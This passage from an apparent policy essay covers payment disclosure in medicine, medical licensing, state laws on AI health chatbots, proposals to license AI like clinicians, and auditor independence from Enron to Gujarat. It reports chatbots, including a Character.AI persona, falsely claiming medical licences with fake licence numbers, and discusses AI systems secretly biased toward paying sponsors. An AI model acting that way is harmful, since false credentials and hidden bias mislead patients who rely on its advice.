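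Publicity about payments in general had a different effect. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* analyses a national survey of 1,388 adults and links the register to lower trust in respondents' own doctors, whether or not respondents knew of any payments to those doctors. Doctors who had taken nothing also lost trust, which is a poor result for disclosure. Advisers in the dot experiment could gain trust by telling clients they had refused a conflict, but a doctor has less reason to refuse a company's money if his patients will doubt him anyway.

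### Effects on prescribing

A register might still change what doctors prescribe. Researchers usually measure this by how often doctors choose brand-name drugs, which the companies promote, over cheaper generics. Much of the best evidence comes from Massachusetts, which passed a disclosure law in 2009, before the federal register existed.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, followed 5,730 physicians in five states for four years. After the Massachusetts disclosure law, doctors there prescribed significantly fewer brand-name drugs than doctors elsewhere. The fall was about 4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, and came mainly from doctors who had accepted little or nothing from drug companies. Those who had received the most did not change. This does not fit Sah and Loewenstein's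 argument that disclosure has a stronger effect when the temptation is larger, because a paid holiday looks worse to outsiders than a free pen.

Prescribing began to fall before the state had released any data, so patients cannot have caused the fall by looking up their doctors. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased, much as the advisers in the dots experiment did. But the same law banned gifts and made companies adopt a code of conduct. The gift ban might have reduced brand-name prescribing even without disclosure, which weakens the Massachusetts evidence for disclosure.

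Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors on either side of the state's borders, as the annuity study did with brokers. Prescriptions in Massachusetts fell for all three types of drug they examined: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. The U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's account of an earlier version put the fall in brand-name statins at 48 to 59%, more than ten times Chao and Larkin's overall figure. The studies cover different doctors and drugs, but the gap is so wide that only the direction of the effect is reasonably secure.

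Weaker state laws seem to have achieved little. Medical Economics reports that research on two of them found a negligible to small effect on switching to generics and no cost savings, and that the data were hard to access. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) argues that the design of the laws explains the difference in results. Massachusetts named individual doctors, published the data and fined companies that broke the rules, while West Virginia published only totals and had no defined way to enforce its law.

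Cheng and colleagues tested this indirectly. They matched each state that had an early disclosure law with a similar state that had none, and compared how payments changed once the federal law covered both. Payments for doctors' travel fell 44% in Maryland relative to Massachusetts, which suggests that the Massachusetts law had already caused a similar fall. They found no significant effect for the other three laws, though the estimate for Minnesota was larger, at about 51%, and only just missed significance. One comparison state for each law and four years of data are not enough to establish that the Massachusetts law worked better than Minnesota's. They also found no significant change in payments for meals, which are far more common.

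The most recent large study concerns the 2021 extension of the federal register. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, used Medicare records on 1.25 million clinicians to compare the newly covered prescribers with physicians, whose payments were already public. They estimate that the extension raised the generic share of prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, which they consider clinically unimportant. Even that may be generous. The generic share rose from 85.00% to 87.27% among the newly covered and from 82.68% to 85.26% among physicians, so the simple comparison is

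(87.27 − 85.00) − (85.26 − 82.68) = −0.31.

The effect becomes positive only after adjustments, including one for the different trends in the two groups before 2021. With or without these adjustments, the extension made almost no practical difference. This may be because most prescriptions were already generic and the newly covered prescribers who took payments received only about $500 a year on average. The broad average could also hide an effect on particular drugs or heavily paid prescribers.

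Publishing the payments did not reduce them either. Guo and colleagues tracked payments from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs to 50,000 physicians for 29 months and found no significant average change once the data went online. Payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. Rhee, Stanic and Ross (2020), in *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, found that surgeons received more payments after the federal law, but that the median payment was smaller.

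### Who can use a disclosure

Disclosures of conflicts of interest usually go to clients, but clients can seldom use them to predict the advice they will get. In Erlei's experiment, by contrast, buyers who saw an AI seller's objective could predict its advice.

Professional training does not seem to solve this. In a randomised study, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of a fictitious drug. Telling them that industry had funded the trial did not change how reliable or relevant they thought the results were. A similar experiment with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. An expert reading one trial, much like a patient with one prescription, cannot see what the result would have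 been without the money.

Disclosure is more likely to work through advisers' own consciences, provided they must disclose a conflict before they accept it. Advisers who can still refuse the money may do so to avoid having to disclose it. Once they have taken it, or if their job gives them no choice, disclosing it can relieve their guilt and make their advice worse. Sah (2023) therefore argues in *The paradox of disclosure* for policies that resolve conflicts rather than merely reveal them. Commission bans do this directly, but they leave some people without advice.

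Researchers, journalists and regulators can compare thousands of cases, which clients and individual doctors cannot do. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a public database of drug company payments before the federal register opened. The American Medical Student Association grades medical centres on their conflict-of-interest policies, and Sah and Loewenstein credit these scorecards with leading many centres to tighten their rules. Such rules can affect patients who never hear of them. When medical centres restricted visits from drug companies' sales staff, their doctors prescribed fewer of the promoted drugs and more generics, according to earlier research described in UCLA Anderson Review. Nobody has traced the effect of publishing payments all the way to better prescriptions, but there is some evidence for each step.

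Drug companies, whose interests may differ from patients', can also use Open Payments to see which doctors their competitors are paying, and offer those doctors more. This could explain the possible rise in payments to heavy prescribers, though Guo and colleagues' data do not establish whether it does.

Open Payments is useful to outside investigators largely because Medicare also publishes what each doctor prescribes. This allowed Nadeem and colleagues to look for a connection between payments and prescriptions. If AI companies had to publish what advertisers and product makers paid them, investigators would also need records of what the systems had recommended, and to whom.

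## Medical licensing and its extension to AI

Publishing the payments a doctor receives may embarrass him, but a medical board can stop him from practising by taking away his licence. AI systems have no careers to lose, but American states have begun to apply medical licensing rules to them.

### How a medical licence works

Each American state licenses its own doctors. An applicant must have a degree from an accredited medical school, pass national examinations and complete a period of supervised clinical training. The licence sets a scope of practice, meaning the services its holder may provide and how independently. Physicians have a very wide scope, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants have narrower ones, and many work under an agreement with a physician. Hospitals also grant each surgeon permission to perform particular operations, review the results and can withdraw the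 permission.

After licensing a doctor, the board relies mostly on others to report problems. When a patient, nurse or hospital complains, staff decide whether the complaint falls within the board's powers. If it does, an investigator collects records and interviews witnesses, and a doctor in the same field often gives an opinion. The board can then close the case, settle it or bring formal charges, which the doctor may contest at a hearing and in court. Penalties range from reprimands, fines and compulsory retraining to suspension or revocation of the licence.

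A doctor disciplined in one state cannot easily start afresh in another. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. Since 1990, boards and hospitals have had to report certain disciplinary actions to it, and insurers have had to report malpractice payments. Hospitals must consult it before they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. Patients cannot see a named doctor's record in the database, whereas savers can look up a broker's history on FINRA's website.

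### A career as security

Medical training takes a decade or more and is worth much less to someone who may not practise. The licence therefore works like a deposit that a doctor can forfeit through misconduct. Let *V* be its value, meaning what he expects to earn as a doctor over the rest of his working life minus what he could earn in another job. If needless treatment brings him *g* a year, and *p* is the yearly chance that it costs him his licence, honesty pays when

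*pV* > *g*.

If a licence is worth $3 million and misconduct gains $100,000 a year, the yearly chance of losing the licence, *p*, has to exceed about 3.3% to deter the misconduct. The threat to a licence can deter at a much lower chance of enforcement than the no-profit rule in *Keech*, because the career is worth many times the gain. But it still depends on someone noticing the misconduct and a board acting on it.

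### Consent and customary care

Doctors also owe duties that patients can enforce in court. Informed consent requires a doctor to explain a treatment's material risks and the alternatives before the patient agrees to it. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court added that the doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his judgment. As with other disclosure rules, the patient still has to judge how much the interest matters.

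In malpractice suits, American courts have traditionally compared a doctor's care with what competent doctors in the same field customarily do. Like the English test, this standard protects bad habits that many doctors share. If a Swiss patient had sued over a needless filling, the defence could have called one of the 28% of dentists who also recommended one. Courts have occasionally required more than customary care. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although doctors did not routinely test people her age.

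AI may change what counts as customary practice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the doctor responsible when an AI system only assists. Some commentators expect that, once such tools are accurate and common, doctors could also be liable for ignoring them. If so, a company that biased its system towards one drug could gradually make that drug the customary choice, and doctors who prescribed it would have a good defence.

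### Whether licensing improves care

Economists have disagreed about medical licensing since the early 1960s. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing lets the profession limit its numbers and so raise its fees. Kenneth Arrow, in a 1963 paper on the economics of medical care, treated licensing as a response to patients' uncertainty about the quality of the care they buy.

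Every American state requires doctors to hold a licence, so researchers cannot compare licensed doctors with unlicensed ones. The closest evidence comes from other health workers. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) used dental examinations of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing did not have better teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. The examiners had no financial interest in finding decay, so their results are more trustworthy than reports from the recruits' own dentists would have been. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that limits on what nurse practitioners may do alone raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths.

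By contrast, Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that maternal deaths fell by several per cent where American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. The results are compatible, because a first licensing law can remove untrained practitioners, while a stricter examination for people who are already competent may only keep some of them out.

These studies measure health and prices, not whether licensed practitioners recommend what the patient needs. Most of the gains they test for would come from competence. The case that licensing keeps practitioners honest rests mainly on professional discipline.

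### How often boards act

American medical boards took 1,196 serious disciplinary actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. Oshel and Steinbrook define serious actions as those that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. From 2021 to 2023, the boards took an average of 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors.

The rate of serious disciplinary actions varied greatly between states. Ohio's board took 1.82 a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighboring Indiana's took 0.17. Pennsylvania's main board, with almost 56,000 licensed doctors, reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are equally good in every state and attribute the differences to the boards. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to differ elevenfold between Ohio and Indiana, though some of the variation may come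 from how boards settle and record cases. The ranking shows that a doctor's risk of serious discipline depends heavily on where he works, but it does not establish that Ohio's board disciplines the right people.

If one doctor in fifty cheats his patients and boards aim every serious action at those doctors, the national rate gives each cheat a yearly chance of serious action of about 4% (0.00081 ÷ 0.02), slightly above the 3.3% needed to deter him in the earlier example. If one in twenty cheats, the chance falls to 1.6%, which is too low to deter him. The threat therefore weakens as misconduct becomes more common. The real chance of revocation must be lower still, because boards also use these penalties for drug abuse, sexual misconduct and criminal convictions, and many of the penalties stop short of revocation.

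Medical boards receive many complaints. The North Carolina Medical Board opened a record 3,938 cases in 2025, more than half of which mainly alleged substandard care, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Between 2021 and 2023, the same board took an average of 27 serious actions a year against physicians. The periods differ and the newer figure includes other professions, but clearly only a small share of cases ends in a serious penalty. Many complaints are no doubt unfounded. However, patients who received needless treatment and felt fine afterwards would not have complained.

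### The warning about Farid Fata

In 2010 Angela Swantek, a nurse certified in cancer care, interviewed for a job at a clinic near Detroit run by the oncologist Farid Fata. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Cancer doctor whistleblower* (2014), she saw staff dripping a drug into patients over an hour, though the injection should have taken about 30 seconds. She explained that the clinic could bill insurers more for the longer treatment. On 14 April she sent the state of Michigan a complaint that named the drugs and described how the clinic was giving them.

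About a year later, the state wrote to her that the allegations were unfounded and closed the case. Fata practised until his arrest in August 2013, after the manager of his practice went to the federal authorities. He had given chemotherapy to people who did not have cancer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Detroit Area Doctor Sentenced to 45 Years in Prison* reports that he gave needless infusions or injections to 553 patients. *Detroit oncologist who falsely diagnosed cancer and treated hundreds*, a report in the *BMJ*, says he received $17.6 million from this work.

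Swantek's complaint was better evidence than almost any patient could have given, since she knew the correct procedure and had watched the staff fail to follow it. A deputy director of the licensing department told ClickOnDetroit that the state had not mishandled the case. Outsiders could not judge the investigation, because Michigan law keeps a file confidential when the state closes it without formal charges, as ClickOnDetroit's *Whistleblower wonders why Dr. Farid Fata was not charged with fraud sooner* (2013) reports. Michigan later allowed the department to open an investigation on new information without waiting for a complaint. Swantek's warning of disloyal treatment was about as clear as a board is likely to get, though one case cannot establish how often boards miss such warnings.

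### Chatbots that claim a licence

Most states punish people who falsely call themselves doctors. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends its version of this rule to AI. Companies that develop or deploy an AI system may not use titles, letters or phrases in the system or its advertising that falsely imply a health professional's licence (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Health care professions*, 2025). The licensing boards enforce the law, and each violation is a separate offence, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

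On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board, relying on an older law, sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a state investigator's conversation with "Emilie", a character presented as a psychiatrist. The investigator said he felt sad and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and replied that assessing him for medication was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. Users had exchanged messages with the character about 45,500 times.

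The board wants an injunction, and Pennsylvania law does not require it to prove that anyone was harmed to get one. The case appears to be undecided. The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter got false Pennsylvania licence numbers from chatbots on five other sites.

A chatbot's false claim to hold a medical licence is unusual among its possible errors because a user can check it in a minute on the medical board's website. Laws like AB 489 stop a system from gaining trust by posing as a doctor, but they do not affect the quality or loyalty of its advice. A chatbot can comply by stating that it is an AI system and still recommend a sponsor's sleeping pill.

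Several private lawsuits go further and treat the advice itself as unlicensed medical practice. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another alleges that a Florida man nearly died after following ChatGPT's medical advice (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). Both suits, which began in 2026, involve serious harm that someone noticed, so even if they succeed, they will do little about slightly biased advice.

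### Bans on therapy and professional advice

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there, and an AI system may not conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. Therapists may still use AI for notes and scheduling, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists bans in Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026.

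Some legislators have proposed conditions on AI mental health services rather than a ban. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of bills in all fifty states, found proposals in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts to require a professional to supervise these services in real time or monitor them continuously. This would make a licensed professional responsible for the system's answers, although a therapist watching many conversations at once may not read any of them closely.

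The reach of the therapy bans depends on what counts as therapy. The Illinois law does not cover self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. It clearly covers a company that sells an "AI therapist", but the maker of a general assistant can argue that it only offers conversation, even if a user tells the assistant about his depression every night. A ban may therefore remove the services built for therapy and leave people with general ones. As with the British commission ban, some people may also get no help at all because they cannot afford a human professional.

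A New York bill, S7263, would cover many more kinds of advice. It would prohibit chatbots from giving any "substantive" response that licensing laws reserve for professionals, including lawyers. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The law firm Dechert points out that a company could not avoid liability by telling users they are talking to an AI system.

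Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the ban would leave courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. For example, telling a tenant how much notice her landlord must give is information, but applying that rule to her lease is legal advice, and a cautious company would have its chatbot refuse to do either.

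Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, also explains that the bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to others. If a bank's chatbot gave biased advice because of how another company had trained the model, the bank would be liable but that company would not. The bank could protect itself by contract, provided it could detect the bias.

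The bill reached its final reading stage in the Senate in March 2026, but senators sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). It has not passed and will lapse when the two-year session ends at the end of 2026.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah has relaxed its rules instead. In January 2026 it began a trial in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. The system may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not change the treatment or handle controlled drugs.

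State and federal law do not technically allow an AI program to refill prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy conditions.

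In the first of the trial's three phases, a licensed clinician has to authorise every renewal. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the system's decisions over the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They disagreed with about 6 or 7 recommended renewals in every 100 requests (0.72 × 0.09).

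About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that Doctronic had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk", and that outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for the company, which wanted the trial to succeed. The state has since begun an independent review.

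The state's medical licensing board did not run the trial, and its members say the programme blindsided them (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). In April they wrote to the AI office with their safety concerns. The board wants the trial halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). Doctors have an interest in keeping prescriptions to themselves, as Friedman would have pointed out, but the AI office exists partly to help companies try new products, so it is not neutral either. The trial was still in its first phase in the latest reports, from the summer of 2026.

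Prescription renewals are also among the easier medical decisions to check, because they follow guidelines and another clinician has already chosen the drug. Success with renewals would be some evidence that the system is competent at routine work, but little evidence of its loyalty, because a system that is not allowed to choose between drugs has few chances to favour a sponsor's product.

### Licensing a model like a clinician

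Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing AI systems much as clinicians are licensed. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, but most do one narrow task, such as reading a particular kind of scan. A general model, by contrast, can answer almost any medical question. One company may build the model, a second adapt it and a third add software to it, and current rules do not make clear which of them is accountable.

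Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out the parallel in detail.

| Step | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Degree, national examinations, supervised training | Tests of set skills, then a supervised trial in approved hospitals |
| Scope of practice | Approved services and degree of independence | Approved tasks, patients and degree of independence |
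| Local checks | Hospital grants and withdraws privileges | Hospital committee sets limits and can switch the system off |
| Continuing checks | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Updated tests every year, with reports on clinical results |
| Discipline | Fine, retraining, suspension or revocation | Probation, required changes, suspension or revocation |

A new federal board would ideally run the licensing scheme, while state boards could handle discipline. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence. The federal board would publish a database of disciplined models, giving patients more information than the National Practitioner Data Bank gives them about doctors.

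Other health policy researchers, including Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter, support the proposal and consider licensing especially important for systems that act without supervision (Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*). *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal, calls it a clever thought experiment but questions whether regulators could easily define who is responsible or find enough expertise. The licensing scheme remains a proposal. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that would let AI systems prescribe without a human's approval, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

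A model is in some respects easier to examine than a doctor, because examiners can give it thousands of cases and retest it after every update. But language models have been reaching passing scores on questions from medical licensing examinations since 2023, and those scores are evidence only of competence. To detect bias, an entry examination would also need pairs of cases that differ in a single detail, such as the maker of a drug.

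### What a developer could lose

Since a model has no earnings to lose, the penalty has to fall on the developer or on someone who works there.

Losing approval could be very expensive for a developer, because a single decision would stop the system's medical work everywhere at once. But developers replace their models often, and losing approval for a model that is about to retire would cost little. The disciplinary record would have to carry over to the developer's next model, as a doctor's record does when the doctor moves to another state. Regulators might also hesitate to cut off a service that many patients rely on. They would find it easier to reduce the system's independence, for example by returning a system like Doctronic's to the phase in which a clinician authorises every request.

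A developer could instead post a bond, a sum that it would forfeit if a regulator proved that its system had given disloyal advice. Building contractors in California already post $25,000 to get a licence. If biased answers earn the developer *G* and the chance of discovery is *p*, the bond *B* removes the incentive when

*B* ≥ *G*/*p*.

Suppose a sponsor pays 50 cents for each of 10 million biased answers, which makes *G* $5 million. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the bond would have to be at least $25 million. Large developers could easily afford this, but small ones might not be able to, much as the cost of a fiduciary duty fell mainly on local broker firms. Ordinary malpractice insurance would not have the same effect, because the insurer pays for the harm and patients can't claim for harm they haven't noticed.

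The third possibility is to make a named person responsible, with his own career at risk. Since 2016, British banks have had to assign each main area of their business to a senior manager, whom regulators can fine or ban if he did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. An AI developer could similarly name an executive to certify that neither the model's training nor its instructions favoured anyone who paid. He could inspect the training records, which users cannot, but he would also need the power to stop a release, so that he would not be blamed for something he could not prevent.

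A supervising doctor would be a poorer choice for this role than the executive. He can judge whether a prescription is reasonable, but he cannot see why the model recommends one acceptable drug over another. He may also stop checking carefully if he agrees with the system nine times out of ten. The executive would be answerable for a bias that recurs across millions of conversations, so investigators who looked for it would be far more likely to find it than a medical board is to catch one dishonest doctor. A board that relied on patient complaints would probably miss both the bias and the dishonest doctor.

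## Auditors paid by those they audit

An executive who certifies that his company's AI system does not favour anyone who paid has an interest in the outcome, so someone outside the company would have to check the claim. Shareholders have long had the same problem with company accounts, and the law gives them an independent auditor. But the company usually chooses and pays that auditor.

### What an audit opinion is

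A company's managers prepare its accounts. An outside accounting firm then examines them and gives an opinion on whether they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the accounting rules. (An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.) The auditors check only a sample of invoices, ask banks to confirm balances, watch staff count some of the stock and question the managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. If they find a material error that the managers refuse to correct, they can qualify their opinion or declare the accounts misleading. They must also warn investors if they seriously doubt that the company will survive the next year.

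Almost every large company gets a clean opinion in much the same standard wording, so investors cannot use the text to tell a thorough audit from a careless one. The auditors' working papers are confidential. Later events seldom show how good the audit was either, because a company can inflate its profits for years and still prosper, while one with honest accounts may fail for ordinary business reasons. An audit is therefore a credence good for investors, who also do not choose the auditor. Managers with something to hide may want a bad auditor, whereas the Swiss patient wanted a good dentist.

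### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, was one of the largest American companies by revenue in 2000. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, had audited it since the 1980s. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep the client, and one noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year.

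Investors could look up the fees companies paid their auditors for 2000, because the SEC had just begun requiring companies to publish them. But like patients who look up payments to their doctor, they could not tell what difference the money made.

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it treated as independent. The rules of the time allowed this if outsiders controlled a partnership and put in at least 3% of its capital. An Enron employee ran one of these partnerships, Chewco, and Enron backed more than half of the supposed outside money. Andersen later said that Enron had hidden this arrangement. If so, Andersen's approval of Chewco was at least partly an honest error. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran other partnerships that traded with Enron and made at least $30 million from them.

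Andersen knew about some of the problems. In its audit for 1997, it proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's $105 million profit by $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen signed the accounts anyway. It judged the sum immaterial by comparing it with a higher "normalised" profit, on the grounds that 1997 was an unusual year. Later, Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's internal group that ruled on hard accounting questions, objected to how Enron treated some of the partnerships. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

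Enron's shares traded at $90 in August 2000. In October 2001 the company cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, mostly to correct how it had recorded IOUs from partnerships linked to Fastow. In November it reduced its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then hardly anything remained of the firm.

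Enron's fees made up roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001, so a firm that cared about its reputation should have been willing to lose the client. The law professor John Coffee and others explained why Andersen was not by looking at incentives inside the firm. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, worked almost entirely on Enron's account, and losing it could have ended his career at Andersen. His team would have borne most of the harm from losing Enron, while the harm from a ruined reputation fell on all 85,000 of Andersen's people.

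It is less clear that the consulting fees were to blame. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a lot of non-audit work from their auditors. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who did a lot of this work for a client were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. Even without a consulting contract, an auditor may go easy on a client that pays $25 million for the audit alone.

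### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set rules for auditors. A month earlier, WorldCom, another of Andersen's clients, had admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting.

| Before | Under the Act |
|---|---|
| Accounting firms reviewed one another's work | A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers, inspects and fines them |
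| Auditors could sell a client most kinds of consulting | They may not sell it bookkeeping, financial computer systems, internal auditing and several other services |
| Lead partners could stay for seven years under the profession's own rules | Lead and reviewing partners must change every five years |
| Managers usually chose the auditor in practice | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor |
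| Auditors could move straight into a client's top finance jobs | The client must wait a year or find another auditor |

The audit committee still pays the auditor with the company's money, and the same firm can keep the audit for decades if it rotates the partners in charge. Independent directors are less likely than a finance chief to want a lenient auditor, but few would want an audit to expose a scandal in their own company's accounts.

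Congress funded the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, through a levy on listed companies based mainly on their market value, so no company can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Congress did not create a similar common pool to pay the auditors.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its staff choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the auditors who did the work. They then publish a report on the firm, which describes the deficient audits without naming the companies. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

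### The record of inspection

The board's most serious finding about an individual audit is that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors found this in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

Like a court applying the duty of care, the board judges how the auditor worked and not how the company turned out. Accounts can be accurate even when the auditor did too little to know it, and inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates do not mean that two in five companies publish false accounts. The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are in a given year, which makes them weak evidence on whether auditing has improved.

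Economists have found better evidence by comparing auditors the board can inspect with those it cannot. Foreign companies with shares listed in America need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused for years to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors subject to inspection warned more often that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market between 2001 and 2008 and were on average worse than the firms that stayed. Part of the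 improvement therefore came from weaker firms leaving, whereas in the annuity market most of it came from firms changing their advice.

The large firms have also cheated the system that checks them. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff used confidential PCAOB information to learn which of the firm's audits would be inspected, and went back over the working papers before the inspectors arrived. Some of the information came from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired. KPMG auditors also shared answers to internal training tests, and some lowered the pass mark so that they passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. The firm paid the SEC $50 million in 2019.

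In 2022 Ernst & Young paid a $100 million penalty, partly because 49 of its audit staff had obtained or shared answer keys for the ethics exams that accountants need for their licences. The firm had also misled the SEC in 2019 into thinking that it had no current problem with cheating. The PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million in 2024 for widespread cheating on training tests, and in 2025 it fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young a total of $8.5 million. Each of these firms had told regulators or clients that its staff were properly trained, and for years outsiders had no reason to doubt it. Cheating on a training test does not prove that an audit was wrong.

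The board's position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. In July the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. The SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members in January 2026, and the board's budget for the year was about 9% smaller. Politicians can dismiss the inspectors even though audited companies cannot, and the industry can lobby those politicians.

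### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this American evidence isolates the effect of letting a company choose and pay its auditor, because every listed company does so. The best evidence comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the terms of the auditor's job for about half of a group of plants and kept the existing terms for the rest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

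Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules contained safeguards familiar from American accounting. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

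These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For the 233 plants in the reformed system, the researchers

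- assigned an auditor at random, whom the plant had to use,
- paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool,
- had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and
- in the second year, tied the auditor's pay to how closely his readings matched the repeat ones.

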